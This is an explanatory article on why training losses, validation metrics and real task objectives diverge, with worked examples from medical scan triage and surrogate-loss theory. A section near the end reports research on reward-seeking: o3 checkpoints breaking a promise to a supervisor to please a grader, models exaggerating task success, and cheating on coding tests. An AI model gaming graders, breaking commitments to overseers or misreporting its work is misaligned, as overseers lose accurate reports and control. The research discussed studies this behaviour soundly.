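# Why a metric can be a poor training signal: differentiable loss, validation score and the real task objective

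## Loss, validation score and task objective: three different measures

In machine learning, developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Training adjusts the program to lower a number called the loss. A metric is a score people use to judge finished outputs, such as the share of answers that are correct. Both differ from the task objective, which is what users want the system to achieve. No metric measures the task objective fully, so developers work with proxies, which are measures that stand in for it.

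A hospital with a long queue of medical scans might use a model to estimate the probability that each scan shows something urgent, and move the high-probability scans to the top of the radiologists' list. Its engineers train the model on cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. From several trained versions, they keep the one with the highest F1 on scans not used in training. F1 is a metric that combines the share of urgent scans the model finds with the share of flagged scans that are actually urgent. The hospital cares about cross-entropy and F1 only as means to its real objective, which is treating patients in time.

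### Parameters, data splits and overfitting

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output for each input. The *Introduction* to the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares them to knobs that change the program's behaviour when turned. A scan model may have millions of parameters, too many to set by hand, so a training procedure sets them using scans that a radiologist has labelled urgent or not urgent.

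The engineers split their labelled scans into a training set, a validation set and a test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes what each is for. The engineers fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to make other choices, such as the design of the model, when to stop training and the probability above which the software flags a scan. They leave the test set untouched until those choices are final, then use it to estimate how the chosen model will do on new scans. All of one patient's scans belong in the same set, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising a patient's anatomy, which will not help with the next patient.

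A score on the training set is a poor estimate because the parameters have already adapted to those scans. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrates this by comparing linear regression, which predicts with a formula of the form wx + b, with a simpler rule that predicts the same constant b for every case. Linear regression can copy the constant rule by setting w to zero, so the constant rule can never beat it on the training data, even if the data are random noise. On new data, the line fitted to the noise will usually do worse than the constant rule. This is overfitting, in which the model fits accidents of the training data that do not recur. The engineers want to know the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on a random future example, and they need held-out data to estimate it.

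Held-out data lose their value if they influence the model, even indirectly. With 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 meaningless input variables, some variables will match the labels by luck. An engineer who picks the best-matching variables before splitting the data has let the held-out labels shape the model. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example of this mistake in which accuracy is 93.3%. It drops to 51.7%, about chance level, when the variables are selected using only the training data.

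Testing repeatedly on the same test set does similar damage more slowly. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* describes a researcher who tests two methods on 100 held-out items. The rival's method gets 68% and the researcher's own gets 64%, and the researcher then thinks of a setting to change. Every further attempt is another chance to close the four-item gap by luck, so Cambridge advises using the test data once, if possible.

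### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is the most familiar metric for a model that sorts cases into two classes. It works badly when one class is rare, as urgent scans are. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a set of 1,000 cases, here read as scans, of which 100 are urgent:

| | Model flags the scan | Model does not flag it |
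|---|---|---|
| Urgent (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not urgent (900) | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged scans that are urgent: 80 / (80 + 90) = 0.471. Recall is the share of urgent scans that the model flags: 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.800. A model can push recall to 1 by flagging everything, at the price of terrible precision, and it can often raise precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low. In counts,

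F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 270 = 0.593,

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives.

The model's accuracy is 890 / 1,000 = 0.890. A program that flagged nothing would reach 0.900, with a recall and an F1 of zero. F1 therefore suits the hospital better than accuracy, but its formula leaves out true negatives, so it does not reflect how many harmless scans the model correctly leaves unflagged. It also weights a missed urgent scan and a false alarm equally, which few doctors would do.

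### Three uses of a measure

Developers use measures to change a model's parameters (training), to choose among finished models (selection) and to judge the result (evaluation). *Evaluation metrics for regression & classification*, a set of course notes from Dalhousie University, describes the training loss as what the optimiser uses and the metric as what people use to decide whether a model is useful. Ideally the two agree, but developers often train with one and report another, partly because each use requires different properties in a measure.

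Training needs a measure that changes slightly when a parameter changes slightly, because that response shows which direction is better. Suppose the software flags scans above a probability of 0.50, and a small change to the parameters raises the probability for an urgent scan from 0.30 to 0.35. The cross-entropy for that scan, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, falls from 1.20 to 1.05. F1 stays the same because the scan is still below the threshold. It changes only when a scan crosses the threshold, and then it jumps.

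The slope of a measure is irrelevant when selecting among existing models, because the measure only has to rank them correctly. The size of the scores hardly matters either, since a validation set full of unusually hard scans might lower every candidate's score by ten points and leave the same winner. Something like this happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers ranked image classifiers for most of the 2010s. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers retrained the main designs of that period on a deliberately different and noisier collection of the same size, and the ranking came out the same. Accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. The essay acknowledges that such contests are usually criticised under Goodhart's law, which says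 that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. It also expresses less confidence in rankings of language models, because some of them have seen more test-like material in training than others.

A measure can be sensible for training and still rank candidate models badly. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a device that diagnoses infection with *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by detecting the worms' movement in videos of fresh blood. If the blood clots, the worms cannot move and the device may miss an infection. The team therefore trained a classifier to spot clotting in single video frames, with seven frames for each patient. The clinic needs one verdict per patient, so the software applies another rule to the frame scores to produce it.

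The team ran two searches for the best hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. The searches differed only in whether the score guiding them was computed over frames or over patients. Across the settings tried, the two scores showed no correlation, and the search guided by the patient score found a model that was much better at classifying patients. The reported results come from the same validation data that guided the search, so they probably overstate the winning model's performance somewhat, but this bias is less likely to explain the lack of correlation.

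An everyday metric such as accuracy sometimes cannot rank candidates that differ in loss. In an artificial test with 5,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues took one set of predictions and made two altered copies, one with the probabilities squeezed towards 0.5 and the other with them stretched towards 0 and 1. All three versions put the cases in the same order and had the same accuracy, 0.769, but cross-entropy was 0.477 for the original, 0.519 for the squeezed copy and 0.547 for the stretched one. This difference matters if doctors read the probability itself, but not if a hospital only needs a flag at 0.5.

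Evaluation asks for a value that means something outside the comparison. The top-ranked model may still be too poor to use, and the hospital has to know roughly how many urgent scans it will miss in a week. F1 does not supply that. In another of the artificial tests, Baygin and colleagues treated a missed case as 20 times as costly as a false alarm and tried several flagging thresholds on the same model. They chose each threshold on validation data and scored it on separate test data:

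| Threshold chosen for | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Lowest cost | 0.920 | 0.435 | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.353 | 0.515 | 274.0 |

With 100 positive cases in every 1,000, the threshold with the best F1 misses 22 of them and raises 34 false alarms, while the low-cost threshold misses 8 and raises about 120. The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and a different ratio would favour a different threshold, but somebody has to choose one and F1 provides no way to set it.

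Metric values also depend on the mix of cases. If a model flags 80% of urgent scans and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, its precision is 0.889 when half the scans are urgent and 0.008 when one in a thousand is. Precision measured in a specialist clinic may therefore be a very poor guide to precision in a general hospital.

Even an honest, well-chosen score on held-out scans does not measure whether patients are treated in time. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five hospital trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, software flagged X-rays that looked abnormal and moved them up the reporting queue. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. Yet the median wait for a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days with or without the flagging.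 Diagnosis took 44 days with it and 46 without, and treatment began after 76 days with it and 72.5 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. In an account of the trial by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, Woznitza said the bottleneck is in the steps after reporting.

Flagging has had better results in stroke care. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, describes a group of stroke patients for whom software that detects blocked brain arteries was associated with a 23-minute reduction in the time from arrival to the start of the procedure. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Stroke teams are organised to act within minutes of an alert. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the likely obstacle in the English trial was the hospitals' limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up tests and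 appointments. A score computed on scans does not measure that capacity.

### How a language model is trained

Language models go through several stages of training, and the measure changes along the way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first stage as pretraining, in which a model with random initial parameters learns from large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The loss is again cross-entropy, so training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model is fluent and widely informed but not yet much use as an assistant.

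In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, has no fixed text to imitate. The model writes its own responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. For some tasks a program can compute the reward by checking the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used this method because all its training prompts allowed an unambiguous check.

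Nobody can write such a check for a helpful explanation or a tactful letter, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, which usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. This method was central to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. People preferred its responses to those of much larger models without such training.

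Pass@k and best-of-N both involve sampling several answers to the same prompt. Pass@k is a metric that measures the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten has a pass@1 of 0.10 and, if the tries are independent, a pass@10 of about 0.65. Best-of-N is a method that produces an answer by sampling N responses and keeping the one that a score ranks highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that best-of-N uses the reward model only to rank finished responses, without updating any parameters, so the same reward model can be used for training in one system and for selection in another.

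## How a loss function guides gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering a loss. It calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

### One update, step by step

The simplest scan model might have one input x, such as the brightness of some region, and two parameters, w and b. It computes a raw score called a logit, z = wx + b, and converts it to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

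The training software then computes the loss. With y = 1 for an urgent scan and y = 0 for any other, cross-entropy is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The next step is to find the slope of the loss. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

dL/dp = (p − y) / (p(1 − p)) and dp/dz = p(1 − p), so dL/dz = p − y.

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves the predicted probability minus the label. Because z = wx + b, the derivative is (p − y)x for w and p − y for b. Finally, each parameter moves against its own derivative:

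w ← w − η(p − y)x and b ← b − η(p − y).

The step size η (eta), also called the learning rate, is a hyperparameter. A deep network has many layers between its parameters and the logit. The backpropagation algorithm computes every derivative in one pass by applying the chain rule through these layers in reverse order.

Suppose the model gives an urgent scan a probability of 0.10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let only b change, with η = 1. The derivative is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, so the first step raises the logit by 0.90. Repeating the calculation gives:

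| Steps taken | Logit | Probability | Loss | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| 1 | −1.30 | 0.21 | 1.54 | Wrong |
| 2 | −0.51 | 0.37 | 0.98 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Right |

The slope is only accurate close to the starting point. A linear estimate based on it gives a drop in loss of 0.81 for the first step, but the loss falls by 0.76. With a much larger η, the estimate can be far off, and a step may raise the average loss over the training set.

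A language model outputs one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The derivative for each logit is again p − y, where p is the token's probability and y is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the rest. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second one came next, the derivatives are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. The step raises the logit of the second token and lowers the other two, the first more than the third.

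### Minibatches

All scans share the same b, so raising it for one urgent scan also raises the probability on every harmless one. Training therefore uses the average slope over many examples. Suppose one scan in ten is urgent and the model gives every scan a probability of 0.10. For every ten scans, the urgent one contributes −0.9 to the derivative for b and the nine harmless ones contribute 0.1 each, so the average is zero and b doesn't change. The model can still improve by changing w if x differs between urgent and harmless scans.

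Averaging the loss over the whole training set before every step would be slow, so developers average over a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. The resulting slope is correct on average but noisy. In this example, the derivative for b has a standard deviation of 0.3 across scans, so the average over 32 scans has a standard error of about 0.05. Roughly one batch in 29 contains no urgent scans, and the step then lowers b. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise but takes four times the computation. Developers usually accept the noise because many quick, approximate steps tend to make faster progress than a few exact ones.

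### Why accuracy gives no direction

Accuracy, like F1, changes only when a scan's score crosses the threshold. On 1,000 training scans, it changes in jumps of at least 0.001. Its derivative with respect to the model's parameters is zero between jumps and undefined at them. When the derivative is zero, the gradient descent update leaves the parameters unchanged.

In the table above, b has to rise by 2.20 before the decision changes. Until then, the slope of accuracy is zero, so it can't be used to tell whether b should go up or down. Testing small changes to each parameter in turn would be impractical because a network has millions of parameters and most small changes would not affect accuracy at all. Some methods can estimate a gradient for such scores, but they add noise or change the objective.

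Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the correct class rises, even when the decision stays the same. The first two steps in the table don't change accuracy, but the third could not have corrected the decision without them. At a probability of 0.53 the decision is already correct, but the derivative is still −0.47, so training keeps raising the probability. This can make the decision more likely to stay correct on slightly different scans. It also means that training is partly driven by cases already classified correctly, so the loss can fall without accuracy improving.

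### How the loss weights different examples

The choice of loss also determines which examples have the most influence on an update. Two common alternatives to cross-entropy are squared error on the probability, (p − y)², and hinge loss. For an urgent scan, hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), which falls steadily as the raw score rises and reaches zero at z = 1. The size of each loss's derivative with respect to the logit, for an urgent scan, is:

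| Probability given to the scan | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The confident mistake in the top row has about twice the influence of a scan at 0.50 under cross-entropy, but only about a thirteenth of it under squared error. The derivative of squared error is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), and the factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. A model trained with squared error can therefore take a long time to correct its worst errors. Hinge loss gives every mistake the same influence, and gives none to cases that are right by a sufficient margin.

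Strong correction is useful only if the label is right. If a radiologist mistakenly marked a harmless scan as urgent, cross-entropy moves the model strongly towards the false label, while squared error barely changes it. Developers with unreliable labels may prefer a loss that limits the influence of extreme cases.

### Cross-entropy and correct probabilities

Scans that look identical to the model may still have different labels. Suppose 30% of the scans in such a group are urgent. Write q for the true distribution (0.3 urgent, 0.7 not) and p for the model's. The average cross-entropy over the group splits into two terms:

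−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q / p).

The first term on the right is the entropy of q, the uncertainty that remains even for a model with perfect probabilities. The second is the KL divergence from q to p, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are the same. Training cannot change the entropy without more informative inputs, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence.

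| Probability of "urgent" | Average cross-entropy | KL divergence | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.184 | 0.30 |

The first three models make identical decisions, but cross-entropy is lowest for the one with the correct probability. This is why the squeezed and stretched predictions in Baygin and colleagues' test had a higher loss at the same accuracy. Cross-entropy can also be lower for a model that makes worse decisions. The model at 0.60 misclassifies most of these scans, yet its loss is well below that of the model at 0.01, whose predictions are mostly correct but far too confident.

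The same split explains why a language model's loss never reaches zero. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and the model can do no better than give each one its correct probability. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. If they give one of two outcomes probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.78 in the order used here and 0.31 in reverse. Developers also commonly use KL divergence to penalize drift in reinforcement learning, where they usually measure it from the model in training to its earlier version.

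### Does the loss or reward become the model's goal?

The loss affects a model's parameters during training, but nothing in the update rule gives the model a representation of the loss or a wish to lower it. When a hospital runs the finished scan model, the software computes a logit and a probability, but no loss. The common phrase that a model "tries to minimise its loss" should therefore not be taken literally. Manning's *How LLMs learn*, a textbook chapter, uses even the word "learning" with reservations, because it implies human-like qualities.

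In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a score for the result. REINFORCE, a basic version, samples a response from the model and changes the parameters by η × R × the gradient of ln p, where η is the learning rate, R is the reward and p is the probability of the sampled response. With R = 1, this is the same step that cross-entropy training would take if the response were the correct answer in a dataset. A larger reward makes the step larger, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

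Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, built on this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, challenging many people's expectation that advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning would pursue reward for its own sake. If a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. No earlier update has strengthened a plan to seize the button. Turner also denied that selecting for high reward must produce a reward-seeker, since it equally selects for anything that accompanies reward in training, such as a tidy floor. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their main aim.

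An answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* distinguishes the training algorithm from the algorithm that a network learns. Its example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the other lever. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters. REINFORCE can train both networks, but only the second adjusts its behaviour to obtain reward. The example refutes any claim that algorithms like REINFORCE cannot produce reward-seeking, but it does not show how often they do so in systems that don't receive their rewards as input.

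In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdrew one of the original arguments, which assumed that a system would have no concept of reward early in training and therefore no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. In this account, a model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test is doing the task in an unintended way, not pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner acknowledges that the two motives can lead to identical behaviour.

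*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the fact that different motives can earn the same reward in training. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and some of the tests are faulty. A model that aims only to write correct code will lose reward on the faulty tests. A model that seeks reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to some other end, will not, and neither will a model that has a separate habit for each kind of test. Training scores alone cannot distinguish among these last models, so the outcome also depends on which motives are easiest for training to find. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a natural candidate because it is a simple goal.

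In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish the task.

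| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The team also varied harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set those other parties against each other, so the shift toward the grader is unlikely to have happened because the models became more responsive to the documents in general.

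This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The result does not contradict Turner's narrower prediction about pursuing the signal for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also includes seeking a grader's approval as a means to something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that written reasoning about rewards and oversight also increased during o3's training. Successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare, though.

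In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist (2026) doubts that reward-seeking explains the faults people see in everyday use. Some models exaggerate how well a task went, and keep doing so even when the user plainly dislikes it. A model seeking the user's approval should stop, so Nostalgebraist considers the exaggeration a habit left over from training. A researcher from the metagaming study objected in the comments that models often cheat in ordinary coding work too, and cited the o3 experiment. Nostalgebraist accepted that models adapt to what they expect a grader to reward, but maintained that only some everyday uses bring out the behaviour.

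## When a lower loss guarantees a better metric

When gradient descent cannot use a metric, training lowers a surrogate loss instead, such as cross-entropy or hinge loss. This substitution is safe if lowering the surrogate far enough also brings the metric close to its best value. Statisticians have proved that this holds, under certain conditions, for classification error, the share of decisions that are wrong. Metrics such as F1 need separate analysis.

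### Why developers don't minimise classification error directly

The zero slope of classification error rules out gradient descent, but a computer could in principle search for the best parameters another way. Even for a linear classifier, this soon becomes impractical, because the search has to compare the different ways a flat boundary can divide the training examples. For 1,000 scans, there can be about a million divisions with two input variables and more than 10²³ with ten.

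*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), the standard analysis of surrogate losses, describes minimising classification error directly as intractable for many useful classes of model. Hinge loss and cross-entropy avoid this problem because they are convex in the model's score: their graphs curve upwards or run straight, with no separate valleys. In a linear model, the average loss is then also convex in the parameters, so gradient descent with suitable steps can approach the lowest value. Deep networks lose this guarantee because their scores depend nonlinearly on their parameters. The 2006 paper reported that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since displaced those methods, but most still train on losses that are convex in the score.

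### Excess risk and classification calibration

Let y be 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative cases, and let z be the model's score. The margin m = yz is positive when the decision is right. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), and cross-entropy becomes ln(1 + e^(−m)), also called logistic loss.

The risk of a classifier f, written R(f), is its generalisation error. Even the best possible classifier may make some errors, so the theory uses excess risk, R(f) − R\*, where R\* is the lowest risk any classifier could reach. The excess surrogate risk, Rφ(f) − Rφ\*, is the same difference for a surrogate loss φ.

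Suppose a group of cases look identical to the model and a share η of them are positive. If they all receive the score z, their expected surrogate loss is ηφ(z) + (1 − η)φ(−z). A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from one half, restricting z to zero or the wrong sign raises the lowest value that this expression can approach. (Calibration of probabilities, which concerns whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, is a different property.)

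Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at m = 0. Hinge and logistic loss both meet this condition. A loss equal to e^(−2m) up to zero and e^(−m) above it is also convex and decreasing everywhere, but it fails because it has a kink at zero. If 40% of a group are positive, the expected value of this loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0, which favours neither class.

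For any classifier and any distribution of cases, their main theorem gives the bound

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ\*.

For a convex, calibrated loss, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − L\*((1 + θ)/2), where L\*(η) is the lowest expected surrogate loss for a group with a share η of positives. Predicting the less common class for such a group adds θ = |2η − 1| to its error rate, and ψ(θ) is the smallest excess surrogate loss a model can have when it makes that mistake.

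For hinge loss, L\*(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, so ψ(θ) = θ. The excess error is therefore never larger than the excess hinge loss. For logistic loss, L\*(η) is the entropy and ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, which gives

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

If 55% of a group is positive, a model that scores the group just below zero predicts negative, and its error rate there is 0.10 above the minimum. Its excess hinge loss is also 0.10, but its excess logistic loss is 0.005. To halve the logistic bound on excess error, training has to cut the excess logistic loss to a quarter.

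The bound works in one direction only, so a high excess loss doesn't imply a high excess error. In the earlier example of a group with 30% urgent scans, the model that predicted 0.01 had an excess cross-entropy of 0.778 but no excess error. The square root in the bound is a worst case, which occurs when groups are close to evenly split between the classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives a linear bound for data without such groups. If every group is at least 90% one class, the excess error is at most about 2.2 times the excess logistic loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 allows an excess error of about 0.01 instead of 0.10.

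The score that minimises hinge loss is 1 for any group with a positive majority, whether the share of positives is 55% or 95%, so the probability can't be recovered from that score. Hinge loss also has a kink at m = 1, which can slow optimisation. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a convex loss can be smooth and still have a linear bound for any task with a finite set of possible predictions. Many researchers had believed this was impossible. The method builds the target error into the surrogate loss and adds a matching rule for turning scores into decisions. The resulting model can also supply class probabilities.

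### When the model class is too small

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem compares a classifier with every possible alternative, including ones that the chosen type of model cannot represent. Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of wx, where w is its only parameter. The data are three points at x = 1 labeled plus and one at x = 10 labeled minus. Any positive w labels all four points plus and gets 75% right, while any negative w gets 25% right.

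At w = 0, each of the three plus points contributes −0.5 to the slope of the logistic loss, and the minus point contributes +5 because its x is ten times larger. The total is 3.5. The loss is convex, so a positive slope at zero means that its minimum lies at a negative w:

| w | Average logistic loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.812 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 75% |
| −0.16 (minimum) | 0.628 | 25% |

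More training would not help, and neither would more data in the same proportions. Hinge loss has the same problem, with its minimum at w = −0.1. Adding a second parameter, b, solves it. With w = −1 and b = 5, wx + b has the right sign for all four points, so logistic loss can fall towards zero.

H-consistency bounds deal with this by comparing a model h with the best one in its own class, H. In Zhong's work they take the form

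E(h) − E\*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(Eφ(h) − Eφ\*(H) + Mφ(H)).

Here E(h) is the model's error rate, E\*(H) is the lowest error rate in the class, and the subscript φ marks the same quantities for the surrogate loss. For logistic loss, Γ(t) is √(2t). The extra term M is the minimizability gap, which is the lowest expected loss a single model in the class can reach minus the lowest expected loss possible if each input could use a different model from the class.

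In the four-point example, if w could be chosen separately for x = 1 and x = 10, both losses could be brought as close to zero as desired. The gap therefore equals the minimum loss, which is 0.628 for logistic loss and 0.25 for classification error. The trained model has the lowest logistic loss in its class, but its error rate is 0.50 above the minimum for that class. The bound only requires 0.50 + 0.25 to be below √(2 × 0.628) = 1.12, which every model satisfies because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

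Theorists disagree about how much this matters for large networks. Mao, Mohri and Zhong argue in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) that the gap is often close to zero for complex networks because they can separate the classes almost perfectly. Cao and colleagues also consider it reasonable to treat such networks as able to represent any function. But *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) points out that H-consistency has generally been proven only for linear models and one-layer networks, which represent modern deep networks poorly. Flexible networks also overfit more easily, and the bounds concern expected loss on future cases, not loss on the training set.

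Marchant and colleagues also found surrogates in current use that have no such guarantee, even with unlimited flexibility. These losses train a "critic" model to agree with a reference model on familiar data and disagree with it on new data, which helps estimate how badly the reference model might perform when conditions change. The team proved that two published versions can reach their minimum without maximising the difference in disagreement between new and familiar data. Their replacement, which does have the guarantee, found a larger difference in almost 80% of the scenarios tested.

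### F1 and the choice of threshold

Classification error is an average over examples, so a surrogate loss can replace the error on each example. This doesn't work for F1, which is a ratio of totals and can't be split into a score for each example.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are urgent and the model's probabilities are correct. It gives 50 scans a probability of 0.40, another 100 a probability of 0.15, and the remaining 850 about 0.018. None reaches 0.5, so the usual threshold flags nothing:

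| Scans flagged | Expected true positives | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| The 50 at 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Those and the 100 at 0.15 | 35 | 0.35 | 87% |
| All | 50 | 0.10 | 5% |

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the denominator equals the number of urgent scans plus the number of flagged scans. Flagging one more scan with probability p of being urgent adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best attainable F1. Here the best F1 is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.20. Flagging the scans at 0.15 lowers F1, even though they are three times as likely as average to be urgent.

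If the predicted probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. Developers do not know the best F1 in advance, so they usually train with cross-entropy and then try different thresholds on validation data. With correct probabilities, this reaches the best F1 without changing the training loss.

A restricted model may be unable to produce correct probabilities, in which case changing the threshold may not be enough. Mao and colleagues simulated data with two input variables and looked for the best straight boundary under F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. This boundary ran at a different angle from the one that ordinary classifier training found. Changing the threshold shifts a line without rotating it, so it could not produce the best boundary. Their alternative uses a more general form of the F1 argument,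 in which a guess at the best attainable score determines how much weight each type of error gets. The algorithm trains with a surrogate loss weighted this way, tries different guesses, and has an H-consistency guarantee.

### Ranking and the survival study

Some metrics depend only on the order of the scores. AUC, for example, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Ranking cases by their correct probabilities gives the best AUC, so minimizing cross-entropy can reach it if the model is flexible enough. Another approach applies a surrogate loss to the difference between the scores of a positive and a negative case. Logistic loss is consistent with AUC when used this way, but plain hinge loss is not, even though it is consistent for classification.

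These guarantees concern the end of training, when the surrogate is near its minimum. They don't establish whether a fall in loss earlier in training means the metric has improved. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) studied this question in *Value-Monotonicity Matters* for models that predict how soon a patient will die or relapse. The usual metric is the concordance index, or C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. A pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter recorded time had the event rather than dropping out of observation.

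Most survival models train on a likelihood, which measures how well the predictions fit the recorded times. Multiplying every risk score by 2 leaves the order and the C-index unchanged, but generally changes the likelihood loss. The loss can therefore keep falling without any improvement in ranking, as Chen and colleagues proved. This is most likely late in training, when the order has settled but the scores are still changing in size.

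Their alternative averages σ(−d/0.1) over comparable pairs, where d is the score of the patient who had the earlier event minus the other's score, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.5 contributes 0.007, and a wrongly ordered pair with the same gap contributes 0.993. The average is therefore close to 1 minus the C-index when most gaps are large, but a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.05 still contributes 0.38.

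The team tested the loss on 18 datasets, using the same network for every loss within each type of data. They ran five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as test data, with three random seeds. In the second half of training they measured the rank correlation between falling validation loss and rising validation C-index. The comparison below is with four existing losses:

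| Data | C-index: new loss | C-index: best existing loss | Correlation: new loss | Correlation: highest existing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer, CT/PET | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
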